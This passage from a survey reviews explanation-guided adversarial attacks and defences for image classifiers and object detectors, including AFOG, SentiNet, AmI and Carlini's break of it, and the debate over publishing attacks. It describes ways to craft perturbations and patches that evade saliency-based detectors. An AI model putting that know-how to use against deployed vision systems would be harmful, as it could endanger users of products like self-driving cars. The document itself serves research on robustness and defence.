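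The next table gives mAP for some of the twelve transformers they attacked on COCO, and for three convolutional detectors on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset. TOG is a gradient attack that doesn't use an explanation map.

| Detector | Type | Clean | AFOG | TOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Transformer | 42.1 | 4.1 | – |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 56.8 | 7.3 | – |
| EVA | Transformer | 62.1 | 12.2 | – |
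| DETA | Transformer | 62.9 | 25.6 | – |
| YOLOv3 | Convolutional | 83.43 | 2.28 | 0.56 |
| SSD-300 | Convolutional | 76.11 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Faster R-CNN | Convolutional | 67.37 | 2.38 | 2.64 |

AFOG cut the transformers' mAP by factors of about 2.5 to 14. The paper's headline factor of 37.8 comes from a variant that makes the detector report objects that aren't there. Yahn and colleagues also report an 82.7% improvement over the next-best attack on Swin-L, but that attack used a surrogate, whereas AFOG used Swin-L's own gradients. Seven of the eleven attacks in that comparison have the same disadvantage.

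Their ablation is more informative because it removes only the map. Adding the map improved the results by 15.1% on average across the transformers, and by at most 30.6%, on the InternImage detector. If these percentages are relative to the mAP after the attack without the map, that attack would have lowered InternImage's mAP from 56.9 to about 10.5, which is more than 90% of the drop to 7.3 with the map. Part of the remaining gain may come from larger steps, since amplifying $P$ has much the same effect as increasing the step size.

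On the convolutional detectors, TOG did about as well as AFOG under the same limit on how much each pixel could change, though AFOG's perturbations had a smaller L2 norm. On transformers, AFOG changed about 97% of the pixels, so sparser perturbations can't explain its results there.

Yahn and colleagues did not test AFOG with a Grad-CAM or integrated-gradients map in place of $A$, so their results are not direct evidence against using explanations. But AFOG does set a stronger baseline for white-box attacks on detectors, where an explanation is worth computing only if it works better than a map the attacker can learn during the attack.

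### Do successful perturbations match the explanation?

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) took inputs that had already fooled a model and checked whether an explanation marked the changed features as important. They studied seven models that classify Windows programs as malware or harmless, and one convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. They explained the altered inputs with LIME for the malware models and SHAP for the digits.

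With two classes, their precision measure is the share of changed features that count against the true class after the attack. On average, 45% of the adversarial inputs had a precision below one half, and 36% of the changes supported the true class. For the digits, these figures were 56% and 49%.

Low precision doesn't mean the attack succeeded by luck, because precision counts each changed feature equally, however much it affects the score. If one change lowers the malware score by 1 and nine others each raise it by 0.01, the attack can succeed with a precision of 0.1. The explanation may also be wrong. Amich and Eshete found inputs with high precision that failed to fool the model, and suggest inaccurate or unstable explanations as one reason.

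They then used explanations to guide the attacks, by explaining each input beforehand and changing only the features that supported the true class. This lowered the models' accuracy under attack by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. The extra drop ranged from 0.4 points on one malware model to 28.9 on another, and was 8.4 on the digits. Even with guidance, 43.4% of the changes to the digits supported the true class afterwards. An explanation of the original input is evidently only a rough guide once many features have changed.

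The result is better evidence about malware than about images. For the digits, the unguided attack added random noise to the background, which is a weak baseline for an attacker who could use gradients. The study also has no control that changes the same number of randomly chosen features. Some of the gain may come from knowing which direction to change each feature, which the sign of a gradient also provides when changes are small.

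### Maps that barely depend on the model

An explanation can reveal a model's weaknesses only if it depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether saliency maps meet this condition. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training set, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

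Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation and from guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, barely changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird's outline was still visible in the maps after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture's structure remains visible whatever the model has learned.

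A map that looks the same for a random network mainly shows an attacker where the edges are, which is already visible in the image. Using the map as a mask might still improve an attack, because many edges lie on the object. A simple test is to build the mask from an untrained copy of the network. If that mask works equally well, the gain doesn't come from anything the model learned. DDSA would be a good candidate because it builds its mask from integrated gradients. The sanity checks also fit the finding by Quan and colleagues that signed maps save an attacker more queries than absolute values do.

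A map that looks almost unchanged may still contain some information about the model. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) compared guided-backpropagation maps for different classes in the same photograph. The maps were zero at nearly the same pixels, but their average values differed by up to about 80%, which the usual rescaling for display hides. This may be why Quan and colleagues could use such maps to train a surrogate, even though the maps were useless as search directions.

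The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed on these images.

How much a detector's saliency maps depend on its weights seems to vary more with the model than with the explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) randomised the weights of three detectors and scored by eye how the maps changed, using 15 detections. A higher score means the maps depended more on the weights. All four methods tested scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 but guided backpropagation scored only 1, partly because its maps showed a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random. An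 attacker therefore can't assume that a method that passed such a test on a classifier will be informative about a detector.

### Explanations and counterexamples in logic

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved an exact link between explanations and adversarial examples in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), using stricter definitions than those behind attribution maps. They define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, where dropping any value would lose the guarantee. A counterexample is defined the same way, except that it guarantees a different prediction.

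Every explanation must contradict every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise some input would satisfy both, and the model would give it two different predictions. A counterexample therefore reverses at least one condition in every explanation, which makes it a hitting set. The counterexamples are exactly the minimal consistent hitting sets, those that would miss an explanation if any condition were removed. The same procedure turns counterexamples back into explanations.

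Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a diner will wait for a table. There are two explanations for the prediction "wait":

- The restaurant is partly full and the wait is at most an hour.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant isn't expensive, and the wait is at most an hour.

To find the counterexamples, reverse one condition from each explanation.

| Reversed in the first | Reversed in the second | Counterexample |
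|---|---|---|
| Short wait | Short wait | The wait is over an hour |
| Partly full | Weekend | The restaurant is empty or full, and it is a weekday |
| Partly full | Not expensive | The restaurant is empty or full, and it is expensive |

Every other combination includes a long wait, which is enough by itself, so none of them is minimal. Both explanations hold for a cheap, partly full restaurant with a short wait on a Saturday. An attacker who changes only the number of customers breaks the first explanation, but the second still guarantees the prediction "wait". Lengthening the wait breaks both. The adversarial example for this input satisfies the nearest counterexample and leaves all other features unchanged.

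The theorem doesn't apply to heatmaps, because a heatmap ranks the pixels of one image without guaranteeing that the top 5% are enough to fix the prediction when the other pixels change. Even if they are enough, the attacker doesn't have a list of the other explanations that must also be broken. The sufficient pixel sets used by BlackCAtt are closer to the logical definition, but they preserve the detection only for a particular choice of masking values.

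Exact explanations also take a lot of computation. The algorithm repeatedly solves NP-hard problems, for which no fast general method is known, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore tested it on small tasks, such as telling a handwritten 5 from a 6, with every pixel either black or white. For one image of a 5, they allowed only 20 pixels to vary. Each of those pixels was an explanation by itself, so the only counterexample reversed all 20.

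The original theorem also sets no limit on how far a counterexample can be from the input. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the original theorem from a later version for a single input. In one of its examples, features 1 and 4 together guarantee the prediction, and letting either one vary can change it. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds a maximum distance $\epsilon$. An explanation is then a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rules out every adversarial example within $\epsilon$. This connects explanations directly to the perturbation budget, but still only for exact explanations.

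### Can attack success measure faithfulness?

Researchers could also use attacks to test explanations. *CAMERAS* (2021) argues that a gradient attack looks for the smallest pixel changes with the largest effect on the prediction, so a saliency map should highlight the same pixels. In an example in the paper, restricting PGD to the regions that the CAMERAS map ranked highly kept the fooling rate the same and made the perturbation much harder to see. The test also avoids a weakness of deletion tests, which cover pixels with grey or black and so produce images unlike the training images.

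An attack can succeed without changing the evidence behind the original prediction. For this reason, *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) rejects adversarial effects as a guide to saliency. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) gives the example of a mask that makes almost invisible changes to a photograph of a tabby cat. The classifier no longer recognises the cat, but the mask is a very poor explanation of why the classifier recognised it before.

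Attack success also favours explanations that show where the output is sensitive to small changes. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that a pixel can have a large effect on the output even when other parts of the image contain the same information. Their method looks for a small set of pixels that preserves the output, so its maps could be faithful and still be a poor guide for small perturbations. The three-feature example showed the same difference between sensitivity and contribution. Using PGD also makes the test partly circular, because PGD follows the gradient and so favours maps that resemble it.

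Comparing the perturbation with the saliency map is no more reliable, because the result depends on the kind of limit placed on the perturbation. *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that perturbations from an iterated sign attack looked unrelated to the saliency map, and suggests that this may be because the attack limited the size of each change but not the number of pixels changed. This fits the linear case, where ranking the pixels doesn't help an attacker under an L-infinity limit.

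Maps computed after an attack vary too. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) found that changing a few pixels of a CIFAR-10 image often drew the saliency map towards those pixels, while PGD blurred the map around the original object. Gu and Tresp found that every method except their own produced maps that looked the same for clean and adversarial ImageNet images, even though the predictions differed.

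Attack success is therefore more useful for rejecting a map than for confirming it. If PGD does no better on a map's top pixels than on the same number of random pixels from the object, the map is a poor guide to where the model is sensitive. If PGD does better on the top pixels, the model is sensitive to them, but they may not be the pixels that produced the original prediction.

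## How do defence studies use the same maps, and why are their aims different?

Defence studies use attribution maps to build training examples, to teach a model which parts of an image to rely on, and to find the part an attacker has changed. Their aims differ from those of attack studies because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, while a defender has to withstand every perturbation within the budget. So far, maps have added little robustness to ordinary adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial images. They have helped more to limit a detector's reliance on the background and to spot adversarial patches, though attackers who plan for a defence can often evade it.

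### One perturbation or all of them

Let $f(x)$ be the class a model predicts for image $x$, let $y$ be the right class, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of allowed perturbations. An untargeted attack on $x$ can succeed if

$$\exists\, \delta \in \mathcal{S}: \; f(x + \delta) \neq y$$

and the model is robust on $x$ if

$$\forall\, \delta \in \mathcal{S}: \; f(x + \delta) = y$$

Each statement is the negation of the other, but a single example proves the first, while the second covers far more images than anyone can test. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or change by one brightness level in either direction, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

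Robust accuracy is the share of images for which the second statement holds. When an attack fails on an image, the model may be robust on that image, or the attack may be too weak. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Adversarial training tries to raise robust accuracy by solving a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

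In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation that increases the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD. If PGD misses a damaging perturbation, the model doesn't learn to resist it.

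Several attacks together can do much more damage than any one alone. Suppose three attacks are tested on the same 100 images, and each succeeds on 20. Each attack's paper could correctly report a 20% success rate, but the number of images that withstand all three attacks depends on how much those groups of 20 overlap.

| Overlap between the broken images | Broken by at least one attack | Survive all three |
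|---|---|---|
| All three break the same images | 20 | 80 |
| The attacks are statistically independent | About 49 | About 51 |
| No image is broken twice | 60 | 40 |

A fourth attack that broke only five images would look weak in an attack study, but it would lower the defender's result by five points if those images had survived the other three attacks. A fourth attack that broke 20 images would not change the result if the first three had already broken them.

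### What each side measures

| | Attack study | Defence study |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Success rate within the budget | Accuracy under the worst attack tried |
| What should stay the same | The image's appearance to people | Accuracy on clean images |
| Cost | Queries or computation per image | Training time, delay and false alarms |
| How far it extends | Transfer to unseen models | Attacks not used in training, or a guarantee for the whole budget |

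A result can therefore be useful for one aim but much less useful for the other. With enough steps, PGD restricted by the DDSA mask changed only 40% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and still succeeded almost as often as the full attack. This helps an attacker who wants a sparse perturbation, but a defender who uses the same limit on the change to each pixel learns little from it, because the full attack is already the harder test. A slow attack that requires the model's weights cannot be used against a commercial service that hides them, but it may be the best test of a defence.

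Zhang and Wang trained SSD on adversarial versions of PASCAL VOC images, with pixel changes capped at 8 out of 255. For each image, they took one gradient-sign step on the class loss and another on the box loss, and kept the result with the larger total loss. This training raised mAP under the DAG attack from 0.3 to 28.5 but lowered mAP on clean images from 72.1 to 48.0. DAG still reduced the trained detector's mAP by about 40%. Someone whose detector is rarely attacked might reasonably prefer the undefended one.

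### Saliency-based adversarial training

PGD makes adversarial training slow because it needs several gradients for every training image. In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020) tried to replace the attack with a ready-made attribution map. If a model is nearly linear around an image, the smallest perturbation that makes class $j$ outscore the true class $y$ points along $\nabla_x(S_j - S_y)$. Finding the $j$ that needs the smallest perturbation takes a gradient for every class, so they dropped $S_j$ and used $-\nabla_x S_y$, the negative of the true class's gradient map.

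The method takes its maps from a separate "teacher" network, or uses the boxes and outlines that people have already drawn for a dataset. At step $t$ of training, it sets each entry of the perturbation to

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \alpha^t \\ -s_i & \text{with probability } 1 - \alpha^t \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the map's value and $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. It then multiplies the perturbation by 8/255 and adds it to the image. The perturbation thus starts as random noise and gradually turns into the map. Mangla and colleagues had observed a similar change in PGD's perturbations during adversarial training.

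A box is a crude substitute for a gradient. The method sets $s_i$ to 1 inside the box and −1 outside, so by the end of training it darkens the whole box and brightens everything else by the same amount.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a five-step PGD attack with two caps. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, supplied the boxes.

| Training method | Cap 1/255 | Cap 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
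| Ordinary | 47.7% | 0.3% |
| Random noise | 61.2% | 2.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ boxes, adversarially trained ResNet-34 teacher | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Guided backpropagation, ordinary ResNet-10 teacher | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Guided backpropagation, adversarially trained ResNet-10 teacher | 63.3% | 3.7% |
| PGD | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| PGD mixed with the previous saliency method | 80.7% | 62.5% |

Random noise accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the only maps that beat random noise at the smaller cap came from adversarially trained teachers, so training the teachers still required running the attack. Guided backpropagation from an ordinary teacher was much worse than no defence, which fits the finding that its maps depend little on what a network has learned. SmoothGrad did better. On CIFAR-100, maps from an ordinary teacher raised accuracy at the smaller cap to 39.2%, compared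 with 33.2% for random noise.

The mixed method, which randomly uses either the map or PGD for each perturbation, is more promising. It improved robustness by a few points in most tests. In timings on two other datasets, it took about 50 to 70% as long as PGD training, assuming the maps already existed.

None of the tests used an attack designed for this defence. PGD did have the trained network's gradients, but five steps is a short attack. Testing with a single attack can also be misleading. On CIFAR-100, a model trained with Grad-CAM++ boxes kept about 64% accuracy under an attack that used saliency maps, even when the cap rose from 4/255 to 16/255. PGD reduced the accuracy of a model trained the same way to 4% at a cap of just 4/255, so the training had protected against one kind of perturbation but not all those within the budget.

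### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, kept PGD in the training loop and added attribution maps to the loss. Their method, EGAT, minimises

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{egl}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second compares the clean image $x$ with its PGD version $x'$:

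$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big) + \lambda_4 \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x') \rVert_2$$

Here $p$ is the model's list of class probabilities, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two such lists are, and $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM map. Training therefore penalises the model if the attack changes either its prediction or its map. The third term pulls the map towards a guide that marks the image regions the model should use. The last term uses blended pairs of training images from the same class and rewards correct predictions and concise, consistent maps.

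Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the guide, to avoid paying people to draw one. This is a poor indication of where the object is, because it marks a white dog on a dark floor but marks the floor instead when the dog is black and the floor is pale. Guides drawn by people raised accuracy on one unfamiliar set of photographs from 39.0% to 45.4%.

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras, and attacked them with ten steps of PGD that could change each pixel value by at most about 5 out of 255. EGAT's accuracy under attack ranged from 42.4% to 98.2% across the sets. On LabelMe, it reached 55.7%, while the best of six other methods reached 7.3%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was close to that of the best methods, and each training epoch took 16% longer. But the six methods did not include standard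 PGD training, which is the obvious baseline.

The ablation comes closer to that comparison. Average accuracy under attack over the eight sets was 58.1% without the guide and 56.5% with it. Without the adversarial term, accuracy under attack on one set of wildlife photographs was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for ordinary training. Most of the robustness therefore comes from adversarial training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guide may lower robustness, but justify it by saying that it improves explanations. Their measures support this only partly: with the guide, deleting the highlighted region hurt the prediction more on four of the eight sets, and keeping only that region preserved the prediction better on two.

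The adversarial term itself penalises changes in the Grad-CAM map, but no test in the ablation removed that penalty alone. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty helps or whether the term's benefit comes entirely from comparing class probabilities.

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on the error that EGAT models make on new images under attack. The proof sketch assumes that the loss changes gradually with the image, but the loss in the bound counts errors, so it jumps between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore not a guarantee as it stands. The experiments used four existing attacks, none of them designed for EGAT, and under PGD with larger caps, accuracy on the wildlife photographs fell to about 10–20%.

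### Limiting a detector's use of context

The patches that Saha and colleagues placed in the corner of an image made YOLOv2 overlook objects elsewhere. Their defence, Grad-Defense, trains the detector to rely less on anything outside an object's box. For a detection with class score $S_c$ and box $B$, it measures how much each location $(i, j)$ in an internal layer affects the score:

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right|$$

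where $A^k$ is feature map $k$. It rescales these values so that they add up to one, then adds a loss of $-\sum_{(i,j) \in B} \beta_{ij}$. The loss is lowest when all of the sensitivity lies inside the box. This is close to a Grad-CAM calculation, but it keeps the gradient at each location instead of averaging it over the whole image.

The next table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC under patches that an attacker can reuse on many images. Saha and colleagues built new patches for each defended detector using that detector's gradients.

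| Defence | Clean images | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Training images with objects pasted in from other scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Adversarial training with 30-step patches | 70.5 | 50.5 |
| Smaller filters in the later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |

Grad-Defense recovered about 40% of the lost mAP and barely lowered mAP on clean images. The detector with smaller filters processes less of the scene at once, and the patch had no effect on it. But its mAP on clean images was lower than Grad-Defense's under attack, so immunity to this patch wasn't worth the loss of accuracy. Adversarial training did badly because patches are slow to make. A version with 2,000-step patches ran for almost six days and was worse on both clean and attacked images.

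Rebuilding the patches makes this a stronger test than the usual fixed set of adversarial images, but the patch was always in the top-left corner and covered less than 6% of the image. Grad-Defense also does not counter perturbations on the object itself, and in the BlackCAtt experiments, perturbations inside the box did more damage to YOLO.

### SentiNet

SentiNet, a system introduced by Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, looks for adversarial patches instead of making the classifier more robust. It relies on the fact that a sticker meant to work in any scene must overpower whatever else is in the picture. SentiNet uses this strength to detect it:

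1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep the locations that reach 15% of its maximum.
2. Classify separate segments of the image to find two other likely classes, and subtract their maps to remove regions that belong to real objects.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many the classifier now assigns to the suspect class.
4. Fill the region with noise, paste it again and record the classifier's confidence. Low confidence suggests that the region changes predictions just by covering objects.
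5. Flag the image if the two results lie too far outside the range for clean images.

SentiNet needs no examples of attacks to set this range. Chou and colleagues tested it on adversarial patches and on two kinds of model that an attacker had altered to respond to a trigger.

| Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a face-recognition model | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower sticker, road-sign model with a backdoor | 85.0% | 13.1% |
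| Digital patch, ImageNet classifier | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch beside a banana, video frames | 93.7% | 9.8% |

An attack study would have no reason to report the last column, but those figures may determine whether the system is usable. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images contain a digital patch. SentiNet would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 480 clean images, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. SentiNet also adds about 2.5 seconds per image, which Chou and colleagues consider acceptable for face recognition but too slow for driving.

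The SentiNet paper considers seven adaptive attacks on the defence's components. One attack optimises a patch both to fool the classifier and to stay off the Grad-CAM heatmap. At the best balance between the two goals, the patches achieved both only about 10% of the time. The paper concludes that hiding a patch from Grad-CAM directly weakens the patch.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, found a much weaker trade-off. They optimised a patch $z$ on the loss

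$$L_{\text{ce}}(\tilde{x}, t) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j) \in m} \hat{G}^t_{ij}(\tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the patch, $t$ is the target class, $m$ is the area of the patch and $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM map, rescaled to add up to one. On 50,000 ImageNet images, the patch's share of the heatmap fell from 76.3% to 6.8%, less than the 8.2% of the image that the patch covered. The success rate fell from almost 100% to 77.9%. Untargeted patches had an even smaller share, 2.6%, and still changed nearly every prediction.

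The main difference is probably that Subramanya and colleagues made a new patch for every image in this test, while Chou and colleagues required one patch to work on many. A patch made for one image may also pass SentiNet's pasting test by failing on other images. Chou and colleagues list such patches as a possible weakness, and Subramanya and colleagues did not test theirs against SentiNet. Even if such patches evade SentiNet, the defence would still force an attacker to give up reusable stickers, which are more practical.

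SentiNet is also weak against large patches. In Chou and colleagues' tests, partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image evaded it while keeping a 90% success rate.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Patch detection rates can fall sharply when the attacker trains patches to evade the detector. Saha and colleagues trained a network to recognise images that contained their patches, and it was right 98% of the time. They then added the network's output to the patch's loss. The new patches still reduced YOLOv2's mAP to 57.7, almost as far as before, but the network recognised only about 6% of them. Blurring the image initially raised mAP under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but mAP fell to 53.3 when they trained patches to survive the blur.

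Some defences fail even against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability), which Guanhong Tao and colleagues introduced in 2018, protects a face-recognition model. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), its premise is that accurate predictions should rely on features people can understand, such as eyes and noses. AmI finds the neurons that respond to these features, then makes a copy of the model that strengthens them and weakens the others. If the original and the copy disagree about a face, AmI rejects the image.

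The abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is one word, "No." Carlini picked a random wrong identity, built a high-confidence adversarial image using only the original model, and checked whether the second copy made the same mistake. If it didn't, he tried again. The median number of attempts was 25, and every attack eventually succeeded. AmI detected none of the resulting images but flagged 9.9% of clean ones. Carlini calls the attack inefficient, and it might not have been worth reporting in an attack study, but it was enough to refute the defence.

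Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) reply in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* that Carlini used a poor setting. AmI multiplies each chosen neuron's activation by $2.15 - e^{-v/\beta}$, where $v$ is a rescaled activation. They changed $\beta$ from the default of 60 to 5, and report that AmI then detected all the images that had evaded it.

Changing the setting doesn't restore the defence. Ma and colleagues changed it after seeing the attack, but did not let the attacker respond. They also give no false-alarm rate for the new setting. For $v = 10$, the change raises the multiplier from about 1.3 to 2.0, so the second copy differs more from the original and may well disagree with it on more clean faces too. To reproduce AmI's published detection rates on other attacks, Ma and colleagues had to choose a different $\beta$, between 8 and 19, for almost every attack. With the default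 $\beta$, AmI detected 19% of one set of patches instead of the published 97%. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so can't choose $\beta$ to suit it.

A defence can also be hard to judge because its test measures the wrong thing. In *SAD*, Tran, Patrick and colleagues (2020) compress the background of an image heavily and the main object lightly, to remove perturbations without spoiling the object. They attacked a classifier with two standard methods, but measured how well other networks could find the main object in the cleaned image. On one dataset, the correlation with human markings was 0.84 under a gradient-sign attack and 0.86 after cleaning. A user would need to know whether the classifier recovers the right class, but they left that test to future work.

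### Do attack papers help defenders?

Many researchers justify their attack papers by saying the work will help make models more robust, and some attacks have done so. Chen and colleagues trace adversarial training to the fast gradient sign method, and its later refinement to PGD, so both attacks became part of a defence. Saha and colleagues presented their patches and Grad-Defense in the same paper, and measured how much the defence helped.

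Other attacks have been used to test defences. Zhang and Wang evaluated their detector on DAG and another published attack, RAP, but trained it on simpler gradient-sign examples. Carlini's attack tested AmI, a defence that had already appeared at a major conference.

In other cases the benefit has not been demonstrated. The paper on RAD suggests AOCO as training data but doesn't report training a detector on it. Subramanya and colleagues hope their patches will lead to better interpretation tools. They show that the patches also fool GAIN, a model trained with supervised attention maps, but offer no fix. Chen and colleagues describe the task-specific relabelling attack of Sun, Cheng and colleagues as "primarily attack-oriented". They cite it as part of the motivation for EGAT, but they train EGAT on ordinary PGD examples, not on relabelled detections.

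There is a good reason why explanation-guided attacks may be of limited use for training. If a map confines the attack to a smaller set of perturbations $\mathcal{S}_M \subset \mathcal{S}$, then

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_M} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \;\leq\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Training on the masked examples prepares a model for a weaker attacker than training on the full set does. The masked examples could still help if PGD tends to miss them, or if the real attacker can only change a small area. Showing this would require training one model on explanation-guided examples and another on PGD examples for the same length of time, then attacking both with methods that neither had seen.

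### Should researchers publish attacks?

Carlini argues that releasing code speeds up progress in the field. He thanks AmI's creators for releasing theirs, which he built on for his test, and hopes that others will release their code by the time of publication. He also released his own. Ma and colleagues used it to generate 6,705 adversarial images and challenge his conclusion, which would have been much harder if he had published only a description. Saha and colleagues give a more direct reason for openness, urging other researchers to pay attention to a weakness that could stop a self-driving car from detecting pedestrians.

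Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe are more cautious in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They accept that disclosing flaws in ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers, but argue that AI researchers can't assume this is true of their own work. Which side benefits more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the method anyway.

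These two conditions favour different choices here. A software company can often remove a flaw with an update, but even the successful fixes above were partial. Grad-Defense left more than half of the damage in place, and adversarial training reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Wang's detector on clean images by a third. The lack of a complete fix favours restraint, but anyone who can train a network can compute the gradients behind most of these attacks, so keeping another variation on PGD secret would protect very little. Withholding makes more sense for a ready-to-print patch that works on a product already in use, at least until the product's maker has had time to respond.
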